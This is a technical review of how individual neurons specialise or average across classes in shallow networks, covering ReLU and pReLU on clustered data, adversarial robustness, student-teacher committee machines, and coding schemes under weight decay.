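Two studies of nearly the same task found ReLU neurons that do not specialise. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that ReLU neurons trained from very small weights learn only the average direction of their class. Li and colleagues proved a version of this for perpendicular clusters with noise. ReLU saturates on one side in their networks too, so one-sided saturation alone does not determine whether a neuron becomes selective. That also depends on how much the weights grow during training and whether noise lets an ignored cluster influence the neuron.

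### The conjecture and the proof

Min and Vidal draw their examples from K clusters whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1. They conjecture that a trained ReLU network computes almost the same function, up to a constant factor, as a feature-averaging network with one neuron per class. The conjecture assumes small enough noise and initial weights, enough neurons and data, and long enough training.

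The first experiment tested this by training 2,000 hidden ReLU neurons on 10 clusters, six of them positive, in 1,000 dimensions. All weights started at random values with a standard deviation of 10^−7. After training, the neurons with large weights pointed along the two class averages rather than single clusters. A second experiment with 20 clusters, eight of them positive, gave the same result.

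Li and colleagues' theorem covers a slightly different setting:

| | Min and Vidal's conjecture | Li and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Training | gradient flow | gradient descent with small steps |
| Readout weights | trained | fixed, equal in size |
| Biases | none | trained |
| Typical length of the noise | much shorter than the centres | about the same as the centres |
| Neurons described | those that dominate the output | all |

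The theorem applies to the logistic loss and to classes with similar numbers of clusters. After enough steps, each neuron's weight vector is nearly the same multiple of the sum of the centres in its class, and the biases stay small. This settles the conjecture for fixed readout weights, but not for the trained ones in Min and Vidal's version.

The theorem describes a limit far beyond practical sizes. It requires the number of dimensions to grow at least like k^10 and the number of examples at least like k^7, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring constant factors, this means ten billion dimensions and ten million examples for 10 clusters. The proof's bound on the probability of failure also contains the number of neurons per class raised to the power −0.01, which falls below one half only with more than 2^100 neurons per class.

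Li and colleagues' experiment is much smaller, with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 examples and five neurons per class. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 10^−5. After 100 steps, each neuron was about equally aligned with all five centres of its class, so averaging also occurs far outside the range the theorem covers.

### Neurons turn first and grow later

Training from very small weights has two phases. In the first, called early alignment, neurons turn towards a few directions while they are still too small to affect the output. In the second, they grow along those directions and the loss falls.

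The phases separate because a small neuron can turn as fast as a large one but takes longer to grow to a useful size. Min and Vidal assume that each readout weight starts with a magnitude equal to the length of its neuron's weight vector. A smaller neuron then takes proportionally smaller steps, but the steps it needs to turn by a given angle are smaller in the same proportion. For a ReLU neuron that starts at right angles to a fixed target direction, solving the equations shows that its weights are within 6° of the target once they have grown tenfold. A neuron whose weights start at a size of 10^−7 must grow by a factor of millions before it affects the output.

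Let c_k be the cosine of the angle between the weight vector w and the centre x_k, and let y_k be the cluster's label, +1 or −1. During early alignment, a neuron with a positive readout weight turns according to the following equation, up to a constant factor:

d(w/|w|)/dt = the part of V perpendicular to w, where V = Σ p · c_k^(p−1) · y_k · x_k

The sum covers the clusters at which the neuron is active. For ReLU, p is 1, so all these clusters count equally. A neuron that is active at every cluster of its class therefore turns towards their average.

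### A one-sided function that learns single clusters

Other values of p belong to an activation function that Min and Vidal introduce, called polynomial ReLU or pReLU. It replaces ReLU's response with:

ReLU(w·x)^p / |w|^(p−1)

Dividing by the power of |w| keeps the response proportional to the length of the weight vector. For inputs of length 1, the pReLU response equals the ReLU response times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. At an angle of 60°, a pReLU neuron with p = 3 therefore responds a quarter as strongly as a ReLU neuron.

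The value of p changes how much each cluster turns the neuron. Suppose the neuron's cosine is 0.6 with cluster centre x1 and 0.3 with x2. With p = 1, both centres have the same weight in V. With p = 3, x1 has four times the weight of x2, so the neuron turns towards the cluster it is already more aligned with.

Min and Vidal analyse this difference for noise-free clusters. According to their theorem, a neuron close to its class average turns closer to it when p is 1, but turns away when p is 3 or more. The second part is not true of every deviation from the average. With p = 3, differences between the neuron's cosines with the centres of its class grow, but a deviation perpendicular to all the centres still shrinks.

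According to the theorem, every single-cluster direction is also attracting for all p ≥ 1. For ReLU, this holds only for neurons that are inactive at the other clusters of their class. A ReLU neuron that lies 10° from x1 and is also active at x2 turns away from x1, towards the class average. The neurons that settle on x1 are those whose preactivation at x2 stays fixed at a negative value, as in the noise-free worked example.

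When Min and Vidal repeated their 10-cluster experiment with p = 3, the neurons learned all ten centres individually. ReLU and pReLU are both flat for negative preactivations, so the difference comes from the rising part of the curve. ReLU's slope is constant there, while pReLU's slope increases with the preactivation, so the cluster with the strongest response has the largest effect on a neuron's weights. The function z²·Tanh(z) produced selective neurons near zero for the same reason, although it is symmetric.

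### Which neurons grow fastest

The direction equation does not show which neurons end up large. The following calculation, which is not from Min and Vidal, shows this for noise-free clusters and trained readout weights.

While the errors are still equal, the length of a positive neuron's weight vector grows at a relative rate of Σ y_k · c_k^p, again summed over the active clusters. A neuron that points at the average of m clusters in its class has a cosine of 1/√m with each of them, so its growth rate is m · (1/√m)^p = m^(1−p/2).

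| Clusters averaged | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1 | 0.41 |

With ReLU, neurons that respond to more clusters grow faster. By the time a neuron that averages over six clusters has grown by a factor of ten million, a detector for one cluster has grown by a factor of only about 700. The detector still exists but contributes negligibly to the output. At p = 2 all neurons grow equally fast, and above p = 2 the detectors grow fastest.

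This explains how the network as a whole can average even though its preactivations are frozen. Each ReLU neuron keeps the set of clusters it started with, and the neurons with the largest sets dominate the output. Smaller initial weights increase their lead over the other neurons.

However, the lead over near-averages is modest. About 1,000 of the neurons in Min and Vidal's experiment support the class with six clusters. With random signs, about 16 of these would be active at all six clusters and about 94 at exactly five. Without noise, the neurons active at five clusters would end up about a quarter as large as those active at six. They would supply about a quarter of the total contribution, measuring each neuron's contribution as the product of its readout weight and its weight vector's length. They would also be hard to distinguish from full averages in a plot, because the cosine between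 the two directions is 0.91.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that pReLU networks learn single clusters for every p above 2, the same threshold as in the growth calculation. Their proof uses squared error, very small initial weights and little noise. Each neuron turns towards the centre in its class that is closest to it in angle at the start. If S is the sum of the squared lengths of all the neurons assigned to a cluster, then S grows approximately according to:

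dS/dt = (1 − S) · S

The neurons assigned to a cluster therefore grow almost exponentially at first and stop growing when S reaches 1, which is when the network fits that cluster.

The proof assumes that each neuron starts clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random weights in many dimensions violate this assumption because they are almost perpendicular to every centre. The particular training examples can then influence which cluster a neuron aligns with. In an experiment with random weights, the neurons took longer to align, but the network still reached the predicted solution.

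### How noise brings ignored clusters back

The growth advantage depends on training the readout weights, which makes a neuron's speed proportional to its size. Li and colleagues fix the readout weights, and their theorem covers every neuron, so another mechanism must explain their result.

That mechanism is noise, which lets some examples of an ignored cluster affect the weights, as in the clipped-ReLU calculation. That calculation held the spread of the preactivations fixed, but in training the spread grows with the weights while the mean preactivation at x2 barely changes, so more and more examples cross the threshold.

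The next table shows how one neuron changes during this process, using the noise-averaged slope of ReLU. The centres have length 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The neuron starts with equal and opposite preactivations at x1 and x2, no other weights, and equal errors at both clusters. As before, the calculation leaves out the noise's pull along the weight vector.

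| Preactivation at x1, relative to its start | Preactivation at x2, as a share of that at x1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.20 |
| 10 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The preactivation at x2 crosses zero after roughly tenfold growth, and from then on the preactivations at x1 and x2 rise together. Their absolute difference then stays at about 11 times the starting preactivation at x1, so it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. A ReLU neuron thus drifts towards its class average if its weights grow many times over before the errors vanish. The table applies to both fixed and trained readout weights, because the readout weight multiplies both clusters' pulls.

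The noise level determines how soon this happens. With a tenth of the noise, the neuron would need about ten times as much growth to become active at x2. Random weights in many dimensions need less growth than the table suggests, because components perpendicular to all the centres spread out the preactivations more from the start.

The growth a network needs depends on its initial weights and on how much each neuron must contribute. Li and colleagues divide each neuron's response by the number of neurons per class, so its preactivations have to reach about 1 before the output does. Alleman and colleagues add up the responses with readout weights of ±1. With 50 active neurons, preactivations of only 0.1 already give an output of 5 and an error below 1%. If the preactivations start near that size, training need not enlarge them much, and many preferences survive. This probably explains why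 some of Alleman and colleagues' ReLU neurons stayed selective despite the noise. Shrinking the initial weights in their network by a factor of 1,000 would test this explanation. If it is right, most of these neurons should lose their selectivity.

In this regime of small weights, noise and long growth, ReLU and Tanh neurons both end up following the labels. Tanh shrinks the initial difference between clusters, while in a ReLU neuron the difference only becomes negligible relative to the weights.

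Kou and colleagues' proof that ReLU neurons keep their initial subsets also fits this account. It assumes that the training inputs are perpendicular to one another, so an update from one example never raises the preactivation at another. But noisy examples from the same cluster share a centre, so updates from a few active ones can reactivate the rest. For regression, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a related, data-dependent selection of a subset of examples as a fundamental difference between ReLU and linear models.

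Positive correlations within a class can also reactivate a silent cluster, as in the earlier example with a dot product of 0.1. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies orthogonally separable data, in which inputs with the same label point in broadly the same direction and inputs with different labels point apart. If a neuron keeps growing towards some inputs of a class, it eventually activates on the rest. According to the paper, simple real data approximately satisfy this condition of orthogonal separability.

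### What happens in the first step of the proof

Li and colleagues' proof contains the same mechanism in an extreme form. They show that, with high probability, every neuron is initially active for at least a few examples of every cluster. One gradient step on these examples moves the weights towards the cluster's centre, which raises the preactivation for the whole cluster. The initial preactivations are so small that this single step outweighs them, so each neuron becomes active for every training example of the class it supports.

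In the experiment, the first step adds about 0.03 to the preactivation at a cluster's centre if all of the cluster's examples are active, and proportionally less if only some are. The initial preactivations are typically about 0.0008 in magnitude, so an inactive centre can become active even if only about 3% of its cluster's examples are active.

Once a neuron is active for its whole class, ReLU acts on that class like a linear function. Unequal errors could still give the clusters unequal weights, but the loss limits this. When the network fits one cluster better than the others, the errors there shrink and the other clusters catch up. Li and colleagues show that the ratio between the errors of any two training examples stays close to 1. The contributions of all clusters in a class therefore grow almost equally, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

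The theorem's condition on the initial weights appears too weak for this argument. It limits their variance to the step size η times k^−5, so their standard deviation can be proportional to √η. The first step moves the weights by an amount proportional to η, which is far smaller than √η when η is small. The lemma that compares the initial weights with this first step therefore needs them to be smaller than the theorem requires. The drift calculation suggests that somewhat larger initial weights would only delay the averaging, but the proof does not establish this.

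Li and colleagues also varied the settings of their experiment one at a time. Averaging persisted with up to 50,000 examples, half or twice the signal-to-noise ratio, slightly correlated centres, and centres of unequal length, but it depended on small steps and small initial weights.

The size of the initial weights matters in this experiment. According to the update rule, the preactivation at each centre of a neuron's own class should be about 1.7 after 100 steps. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 10^−5, the preactivation starts at about 0.0006 and grows by a factor of about 3,000. If the standard deviation is 10^−3, it grows by a factor of only about 30, and the random starting vector has a length of 0.055, not much less than the 0.07 that training adds. In that case, the final weights still contain a large random part, even if the neuron has become active at every cluster.

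### The cost in robustness

Both groups study averaging because it makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the network misclassify it. Frei, Vardi and colleagues had already proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) that gradient flow leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions that generalise well on clustered data but are vulnerable to these attacks. Their result holds for any initialisation, but it does not identify what individual neurons learn. Min and Vidal proposed that averaging explains the vulnerability.

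For K perpendicular centres of length 1, an attack of length 1/√K is enough to make the averaging network misclassify an input. As in the four-cluster example, the attack combines small shifts along all the centres.

Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that no classifier can keep high accuracy under attacks of length √2/2, or about 0.71. Two centres are √2 apart, so an attack of half that length can move many inputs to the boundary between them. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest centre comes close to this limit when the noise is small. The averaging network fails at length 0.32 with 10 clusters and 0.22 with 20. With K clusters, it fails at a length √(K/2) times smaller than the limit.

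One neuron per cluster is not enough to avoid this. Suppose a ReLU network without biases has one detector for each of 10 centres, five per class. An attacker can slightly weaken the correct detector and slightly activate all five detectors of the other class. An attack of length 1/√6 (about 0.41) then succeeds, so this network is only a little more robust than one that averages. To be robust, a network must also suppress weak responses. Suitable biases can do this, and so can pReLU, because raising a small response to a power makes it much smaller.

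In 2025, Min and Vidal compared several networks on data with 20 clusters, 12 positive and eight negative. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a Tanh network and a linear classifier all fell well short of the best possible robustness. A pReLU network with p = 3 came close to it. This advantage also required small initial weights and disappeared when the researchers left out the division by |w|^(p−1). Networks with and without this division can represent the same functions, so the difference comes from how gradient descent trains them.

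pReLU also helps on real images. In their 2024 paper, Min and Vidal trained networks to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection and attacked the test images with changes of length 1:

| | ReLU (p = 1) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |

This task has no hidden clusters by design, since each digit has its own label. In another test, the networks had to tell even digits from odd ones, so each label covered five digits. pReLU again improved robustness, but its neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that robustness improved because the neurons' hidden responses varied in more directions than those of ReLU neurons. The MNIST results therefore support pReLU as a defence more than the account of what single neurons learn.

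### Labels for the clusters

Li and colleagues keep the ReLU activation but label each example by its cluster instead of its class. The network then has k outputs, one for each cluster, and each output has its own group of ReLU neurons. They prove that every neuron in a group aligns with the centre of the matching cluster. Summing the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class gives a two-class classifier whose robustness is the best possible up to a constant factor.

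The change follows from the update formula, in which the error at output j starts at 1 − 1/k for examples of cluster j and −1/k for all others. Only one cluster now pulls each neuron towards itself, so the neuron no longer averages over several. The step that turns outputs into probabilities also suppresses weak responses, and single-cluster detectors need this suppression to be robust.

Detailed labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that classifies all k clusters almost perfectly, even though each neuron points in the direction of its own cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network is about as easy to attack as one whose neurons average over their class. The gain in robustness from detailed labels therefore depends on gradient descent finding the solution with separate detectors.

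The image experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, either with all ten labels or with two labels that covered five classes each. With the ten outputs converted into a two-class decision for a fair comparison, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust to attacks on both datasets. On the synthetic clusters, training on adversarial examples also pushed neurons towards single clusters, but it did so less strongly than detailed labels and gave slightly less robustness than they did.

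In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that had already learned the ten classes, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer ReLU network of 30 hidden neurons, and trained only the new layers. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, each hidden neuron's weights aligned about equally with all five classes under its label, but when each class had its own label, they aligned mainly with one class.

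This is the closest evidence for averaging on photographs, but it doesn't describe single neurons, because each plotted weight vector is the mean of three. Three neurons that preferred different classes could therefore look like one that averages them. The earlier training had also separated the ten classes, so their features are more like the theory's tidy clusters than raw photographs are.

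## Specialisation when a student network learns from a teacher network

Giving each cluster its own label builds the differences between clusters into the target. The student–teacher model also builds distinct features into the target. A teacher network with fixed weights computes the correct output for every input, and a student network learns to reproduce that output from examples. Since researchers know the teacher's neurons, they can check what each student neuron has learned.

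In the standard version, called the soft committee machine, both networks have one hidden layer, the same activation function and no biases. All readout weights are fixed at the same positive value. The inputs are random vectors without clusters or classes, and the student minimises the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Specialisation here means that each student neuron comes to match a different teacher neuron.

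With rare exceptions, a student with as many neurons as its teacher can reach zero error only if its neurons match the teacher's one by one. Selectivity within a class is not required in this way, because a network can reach zero error on the four-cluster task with or without neurons that distinguish x1 from x2.

### The unspecialised plateau

*Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) uses three numbers, called order parameters, to describe a student. All weight vectors have the same length, and the teacher's are perpendicular to each other. R is the cosine of the angle between a student neuron and its own teacher neuron, S is the cosine with every other teacher neuron, and C is the cosine between two student neurons. A perfect copy has R = 1 and S = C = 0. If R = S, the student is unspecialised, because every student neuron resembles all teacher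 neurons equally.

With few examples, students stay in this unspecialised state. In a large network with K hidden neurons, R and S are then both 1/K. The sum of the student's weight vectors matches the sum of the teacher's, so the student has learned the part of the target that is linear in the input. For ReLU, this lowers the error from 0.341 to 0.091, where it stays until the neurons specialise. *Neural networks: from the perceptron to deep nets*, a 2023 review chapter, describes committee machines in this regime as equivalent to linear models and notes that specialisation requires nonlinear neurons. The output of a linear network depends only on the sum of its weight vectors, so matching individual teacher neurons would not lower the error further.

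More data break the symmetry between the neurons. Oostwal and colleagues treat training as a noisy search that has reached equilibrium. Far more weight settings are unspecialised than specialised, which favours the unspecialised state when there are few examples. Each additional example makes settings with higher error less likely relative to those with lower error, until the specialised state's lower error outweighs its rarity. Oostwal and colleagues measure the amount of data as α = βP/(KN), where P is the number of examples, KN is the number of trainable weights and β is large when the noise is weak. They study the limit of very strong noise and correspondingly many examples.

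### A gradual transition for ReLU and a jump for S-shaped neurons

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, found that in networks with S-shaped activation functions and two hidden neurons, specialisation grows gradually from zero once there are enough data, while with three or more hidden neurons it appears in a jump. Oostwal and colleagues later reproduced this result with erf and found that ReLU networks specialise gradually whatever their size.

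| Hidden neurons | erf | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | gradual, at α ≈ 23.7 | gradual, at α ≈ 6.1 |
| 5 (erf) or 10 (ReLU) | jump, at α ≈ 46.6 | gradual, at α ≈ 6.2 |
| very many | jump, at α ≈ 69.1 | gradual, at α = 2π ≈ 6.28 |

The values of α can't be compared between the two columns because they depend on the scale of the activation function. The important difference is which other states compete with the specialised one. In the erf network with five neurons, the specialised state becomes the best one at α ≈ 46.6, but the unspecialised state remains a local optimum until α ≈ 62.8. A poorly performing state with R < S then replaces it and persists however many examples there are. In large erf networks, the unspecialised state persists up to α = 4πK, a limit that grows with the size of the network. Training can therefore stay in a poor state even with many more examples than the specialised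 state needs to become the best one.

ReLU networks also have a competing state whose error is almost as low as that of the specialised state. In this state, each student neuron points away from its own teacher neuron, so R is negative, and it has a small positive overlap with the other teacher neurons. For a teacher neuron with preactivation z, the anti-aligned student neuron contributes max(0, −z). The other student neurons each overlap slightly with this teacher neuron, so together they contribute approximately z, apart from a constant. The sum matches the teacher neuron's output because max(0, −z) + z = max(0, z). The approximation becomes exact as the number of neurons grows, so in very large networks the two states have the same error.

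Oostwal and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 50 inputs and four hidden neurons, averaging over 20 runs. Both ReLU states were stable throughout the runs and had similar errors. But they chose starting weights that favoured one state or the other, so the simulations do not show how often ordinary training reaches each.

In *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, Afanah and Rosenow (2026) find that the transition is gradual at every noise level, not just in the strong-noise limit, for large ReLU networks with many more inputs than hidden neurons. The transition occurs at 2π/β + (π − 2)/2 examples per trainable weight, which falls to about 0.57 as the noise vanishes. Their calculation also describes equilibrium, so it does not give the path that training takes.

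### Even and odd components

Decomposing the activation function f into Hermite polynomials explains why the two kinds of function behave differently. The first few polynomials are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. If z follows a standard normal distribution, these polynomials are uncorrelated, so f(z) splits into separate linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order components. The coefficient μ_n is the average of the product of f(z) and the nth polynomial, and the nth component contributes μ_n²/n! to the variance of f(z).

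Polynomials of even degree are even functions, and those of odd degree are odd. Since ReLU is a straight line plus an even function, its only odd component is the linear one. Tanh and erf are odd, so they have no even components at all. Their shares of the variance are:

| Component | ReLU | erf |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73.3% | 95.5% |
| Quadratic | 23.3% | 0 |
| Cubic | 0 | 4.0% |
| Quartic | 1.9% | 0 |
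| Higher | 1.4% | 0.5% |

A student on the unspecialised plateau has learned only the linear component. This removes 95.5% of the initial error with erf but only 73.3% with ReLU, so an erf student has much less to gain from specialising.

In *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*, Citton, Richert and Biehl (2024) use this decomposition to calculate learning curves for any activation function. The parity is visible in their approximation errors as they add terms to the series. The error for ReLU and its smooth variant GELU drops at every second term, and the error for erf drops at the terms in between.

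The components also determine whether specialisation starts gradually or with a jump. Let Δ = R − S. For very many neurons, Oostwal and colleagues' theory can be rewritten so that the equilibrium state is the one with the lowest value of:

F(Δ) = −½ log(1 − Δ²) − α(μ2²Δ²/2! + μ3²Δ³/3! + μ4²Δ⁴/4! + …)

The first term is the penalty for the rarity of specialised weights, and the second is the reduction in error. The unspecialised state has Δ = 0 and F = 0. Near Δ = 0, the penalty is about Δ²/2, and only the quadratic component produces a reduction of the same order. The unspecialised state therefore becomes unstable at α = 1/μ2². For ReLU, μ2² is 1/(2π), so the critical value is 2π. All the powers of Δ in ReLU's formula are even, so Δ and −Δ are equally good, as Oostwal and colleagues found.

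For erf, μ2 is zero, so the unspecialised state never becomes unstable on this scale. The cubic component can outweigh the penalty only when Δ is large. It first does so at α ≈ 69.1, where the best value of Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.75.

Richert, Straat and colleagues (2023) provide a test of this explanation in *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis*. GELU, like ReLU, is the sum of a linear and an even part, but it is not convex. Its transition is still gradual, so a gradual transition does not require convexity. When Richert and colleagues mixed in even a small amount of erf, the transition became a jump. In the formula, the mixture adds a Δ³ term, which makes a clearly specialised state better than the unspecialised one while the unspecialised one is still stable.

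### Wide networks trained by gradient descent

The equilibrium results assume many more inputs than hidden neurons. When the two numbers are comparable, the error of a ReLU network falls smoothly as the amount of data grows, without the sharp transition, according to *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025). Specialisation can still begin at a distinct time during training.

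In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) study this case for students and teachers with the same number of hidden neurons, k. The teacher's weights are random, and the student learns by gradient descent on one new example at a time. In their main simulations, the networks have 200 hidden neurons and 50 inputs.

ReLU students first learn the linear component, after a number of steps proportional to the number of inputs d, and then the quadratic component, after a number proportional to d². Neither stage requires specialisation. The quadratic component is the same for many rotated mixtures of the teacher's weight vectors, so a student can reproduce it while every student neuron still has only small overlaps with individual teacher neurons. Tanh has no quadratic component, so tanh students skip that stage.

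The lowest component above the quadratic one then drives specialisation. Its degree r is 4 for ReLU and 3 for Tanh. At a fixed learning rate, the time until specialisation grows like k^(1+r/2), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling both the number of neurons and the number of inputs therefore makes this time about 8 times longer for ReLU and 5.7 times longer for Tanh. Simulations with up to 560 neurons and 560 inputs followed the predicted scaling.

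The degree r also determines what happens to a neuron that starts out pointing slightly away from a teacher neuron. At the start of specialisation, the overlap ω between the two changes at a rate proportional to ω^(r−1). For Tanh, this is ω², which is positive even if ω is negative, so positive overlaps grow and negative ones shrink towards zero. For ReLU, it is ω³, which has the same sign as ω, so positive overlaps grow and negative ones become more negative.

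The simulations show the same difference. Some ReLU neurons aligned with teacher neurons and others anti-aligned, and the starting weights determined which. All Tanh neurons ended up correctly aligned, although some pairs temporarily pointed in opposite directions during training. Because Tanh is odd, the responses of such a pair cancel in the output, which can lower the error for a while.

ELU, another smooth relative of ReLU, has both even and odd components in addition to its linear one. Its neurons also aligned correctly, without forming opposed pairs.

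### Why anti-aligned ReLU neurons stay stuck

A neuron that points away from its teacher neuron leaves a linear error, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, find that the correctly aligned neurons turn slightly to compensate for part of this error. This reduces the gradient on the anti-aligned neurons to zero, so they do not turn round. The network is then in a local minimum, where no small change to its weights lowers the error, although a perfect solution exists elsewhere.

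Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved with computer assistance that such minima exist for 6 to 20 neurons even when the error is averaged over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data does not cause them. In their experiments, larger networks got stuck more often. Huang and colleagues followed training from 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons. The final errors clustered at a few distinct levels, each corresponding to a particular number of anti-aligned neurons.

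Adding neurons to the student helps in these cases. With 19 student neurons for the 17 teacher neurons, most of Huang and colleagues' runs ended with an error near zero. But in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with two inputs and three neurons for which a bad local minimum remains however wide the student is.

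They also prove that a direct linear connection from input to output removes these minima if the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane, all readout weights are positive or zero, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. The connection can supply the missing z, so an anti-aligned neuron becomes as good as an aligned one. The connection is unnecessary if the teacher's weight vectors add up to zero, as three vectors of equal length at 120° to each other do. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) points out that the linear errors then cancel, so a student whose neurons are all anti-aligned copies the teacher perfectly.

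How much anti-alignment increases the error therefore depends on how well the network can produce a linear function in other ways. Oostwal and colleagues' result for large networks suggests that the increase becomes small when many neurons contribute. An anti-aligned neuron is still specialised, because its weight vector lies along the right axis in input space even though its sign is wrong.

### Why Tanh neurons specialise here

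In the four-cluster task, clusters x1 and x2 have the same label, so nothing in the target stops a Tanh neuron's preference between them from shrinking. In the student–teacher task, student neurons that all resemble each other fail to learn the teacher's cubic component, and the remaining error moves them towards different teacher neurons. Tanh neurons can therefore specialise when the target contains distinct features for them to match.

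The alignment of students with their teachers also depends on a different symmetry. Whether the activation function saturates at one end or both explains much of what happens within a class, but it does not predict this alignment. Leaky ReLU saturates at neither end and softplus only on the left, yet Zhou, Barbier and Goldt group both with ReLU because all three are a straight line plus an even function. ELU also saturates only on the left, but its neurons align correctly because it has a cubic component.

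The sign ambiguity of ReLU neurons depends on the bend being exactly at zero. If every neuron in both networks had the same nonzero bias b, the activation function would effectively be max(z + b, 0), which has a cubic component. The overlaps would then no longer grow equally well in both directions, and fewer neurons should get stuck. Training students and teachers with a shared bias would test this prediction.

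## Which neurons carry the classes after long regularised training

In the networks discussed so far, a neuron's starting weights largely determine what it learns. If training continues for a very long time with noise and weight decay, the starting weights matter less, and the network drifts towards solutions that have small weights and that many different weight settings can produce. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) examines what single neurons do in such solutions, using very wide networks with linear, sigmoidal or ReLU neurons. The three types of network differ mainly in how many neurons carry class information.

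### Sampling networks that fit the data

Many weight settings fit the same training data. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky assign a probability to each setting and draw networks at random from this distribution. The probability is proportional to:

e^(−E/T − R)

Here E is half the sum of the squared errors on the training data, R is a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights, and T, the temperature, controls how much error the sampled networks can have. When T is close to zero, nearly every sampled network fits the data, and networks with small weights are more likely than networks with large ones. Gradient descent with weight decay and added noise also samples from this distribution if it runs for long enough.

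The network averages its neurons' contributions instead of summing them. If 500 neurons respond at random, their contributions largely cancel, and the average is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.04, in size. To produce an output near 1, the neurons' responses must align with their readout weights, so the hidden layer must learn something about the task. Very large readout weights could offset the averaging, but van Meegen and Sompolinsky prevent this with a penalty on these weights that gets stricter as the number of training examples grows. They suspect that researchers had not noticed such clear coding schemes earlier because ordinary training doesn't adjust weight decay in this way.

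### Three coding schemes

A neuron's code is the set of classes that activate it, and a layer's coding scheme is the collection of its neurons' codes. In the main example, the inputs are perpendicular to each other and belong to three classes, one with half of the inputs and two with a quarter each. The network has one output per class, with a target of 1 for inputs of that class and a lower value for all others.

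| | Linear | Sigmoidal | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 200 in each of two layers | 500 | 500 |
| Training inputs | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Target for the other classes | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neurons that carry the classes | all, to different degrees | large groups with the same code | three, one per class |
| Name of the scheme | analog | redundant | sparse |

In the linear network, every neuron responds to every class, with strengths that depend on its readout weights. These weights follow a normal distribution, so the neurons do not fall into separate types.

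The sigmoidal neurons, whose responses range from 0 to 1, fall into four groups. Each group has a code, with 1 for each class that activates its neurons and 0 for each class that doesn't. The codes are 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 and, in a small group, 1-1-1. Neurons with the code 1-1-0 have positive readout weights for the first two classes and negative ones for the third. The theory also allows solutions with only three codes, which are enough to solve the task, but these are much less probable than the solution with four.

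In the ReLU network, three neurons respond very strongly, each to one class. The other 497 all have similar, much weaker responses that carry little information about the class.

These networks differ in size and targets, but van Meegen and Sompolinsky also tested all three activation functions on a two-class task with 500 neurons, 500 inputs and targets of +1 and −1. The same three schemes appeared, so the main contrast comes from the activation function.

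The targets do affect which codes the sigmoidal neurons use:

| Target for the other classes | Codes in the sigmoidal network |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, 1-1-1 |

Neurons that respond to a single class disappear as the lower target rises, probably because the networks have no biases, so the hidden neurons must also supply the part of the output that all classes share. A neuron's code therefore depends partly on the numbers used to represent the labels, even when the classes stay the same.

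### Why ReLU permits a few very large neurons

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's preactivation by a positive number multiplies its response by the same number. If its incoming and readout weights all grow by a factor of √n, its contribution to the output therefore grows by a factor of n, and so does the penalty on its squared weights. One such neuron can replace n identical smaller ones without increasing the penalty.

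Suppose 500 neurons each respond to a class with strength 1 and have a readout weight of 1, which gives an average contribution of 1. A single ReLU neuron can produce the same average on its own if its response and readout weight are both about 22. Its squared readout weight is then 500, the same as the total for the 500 neurons. A single sigmoidal neuron can't respond more strongly than 1, so it would need a readout weight of 500, whose square is 250,000. Because of this upper limit on the response, the penalty on squared readout weights is much smaller when many sigmoidal neurons respond to the class.

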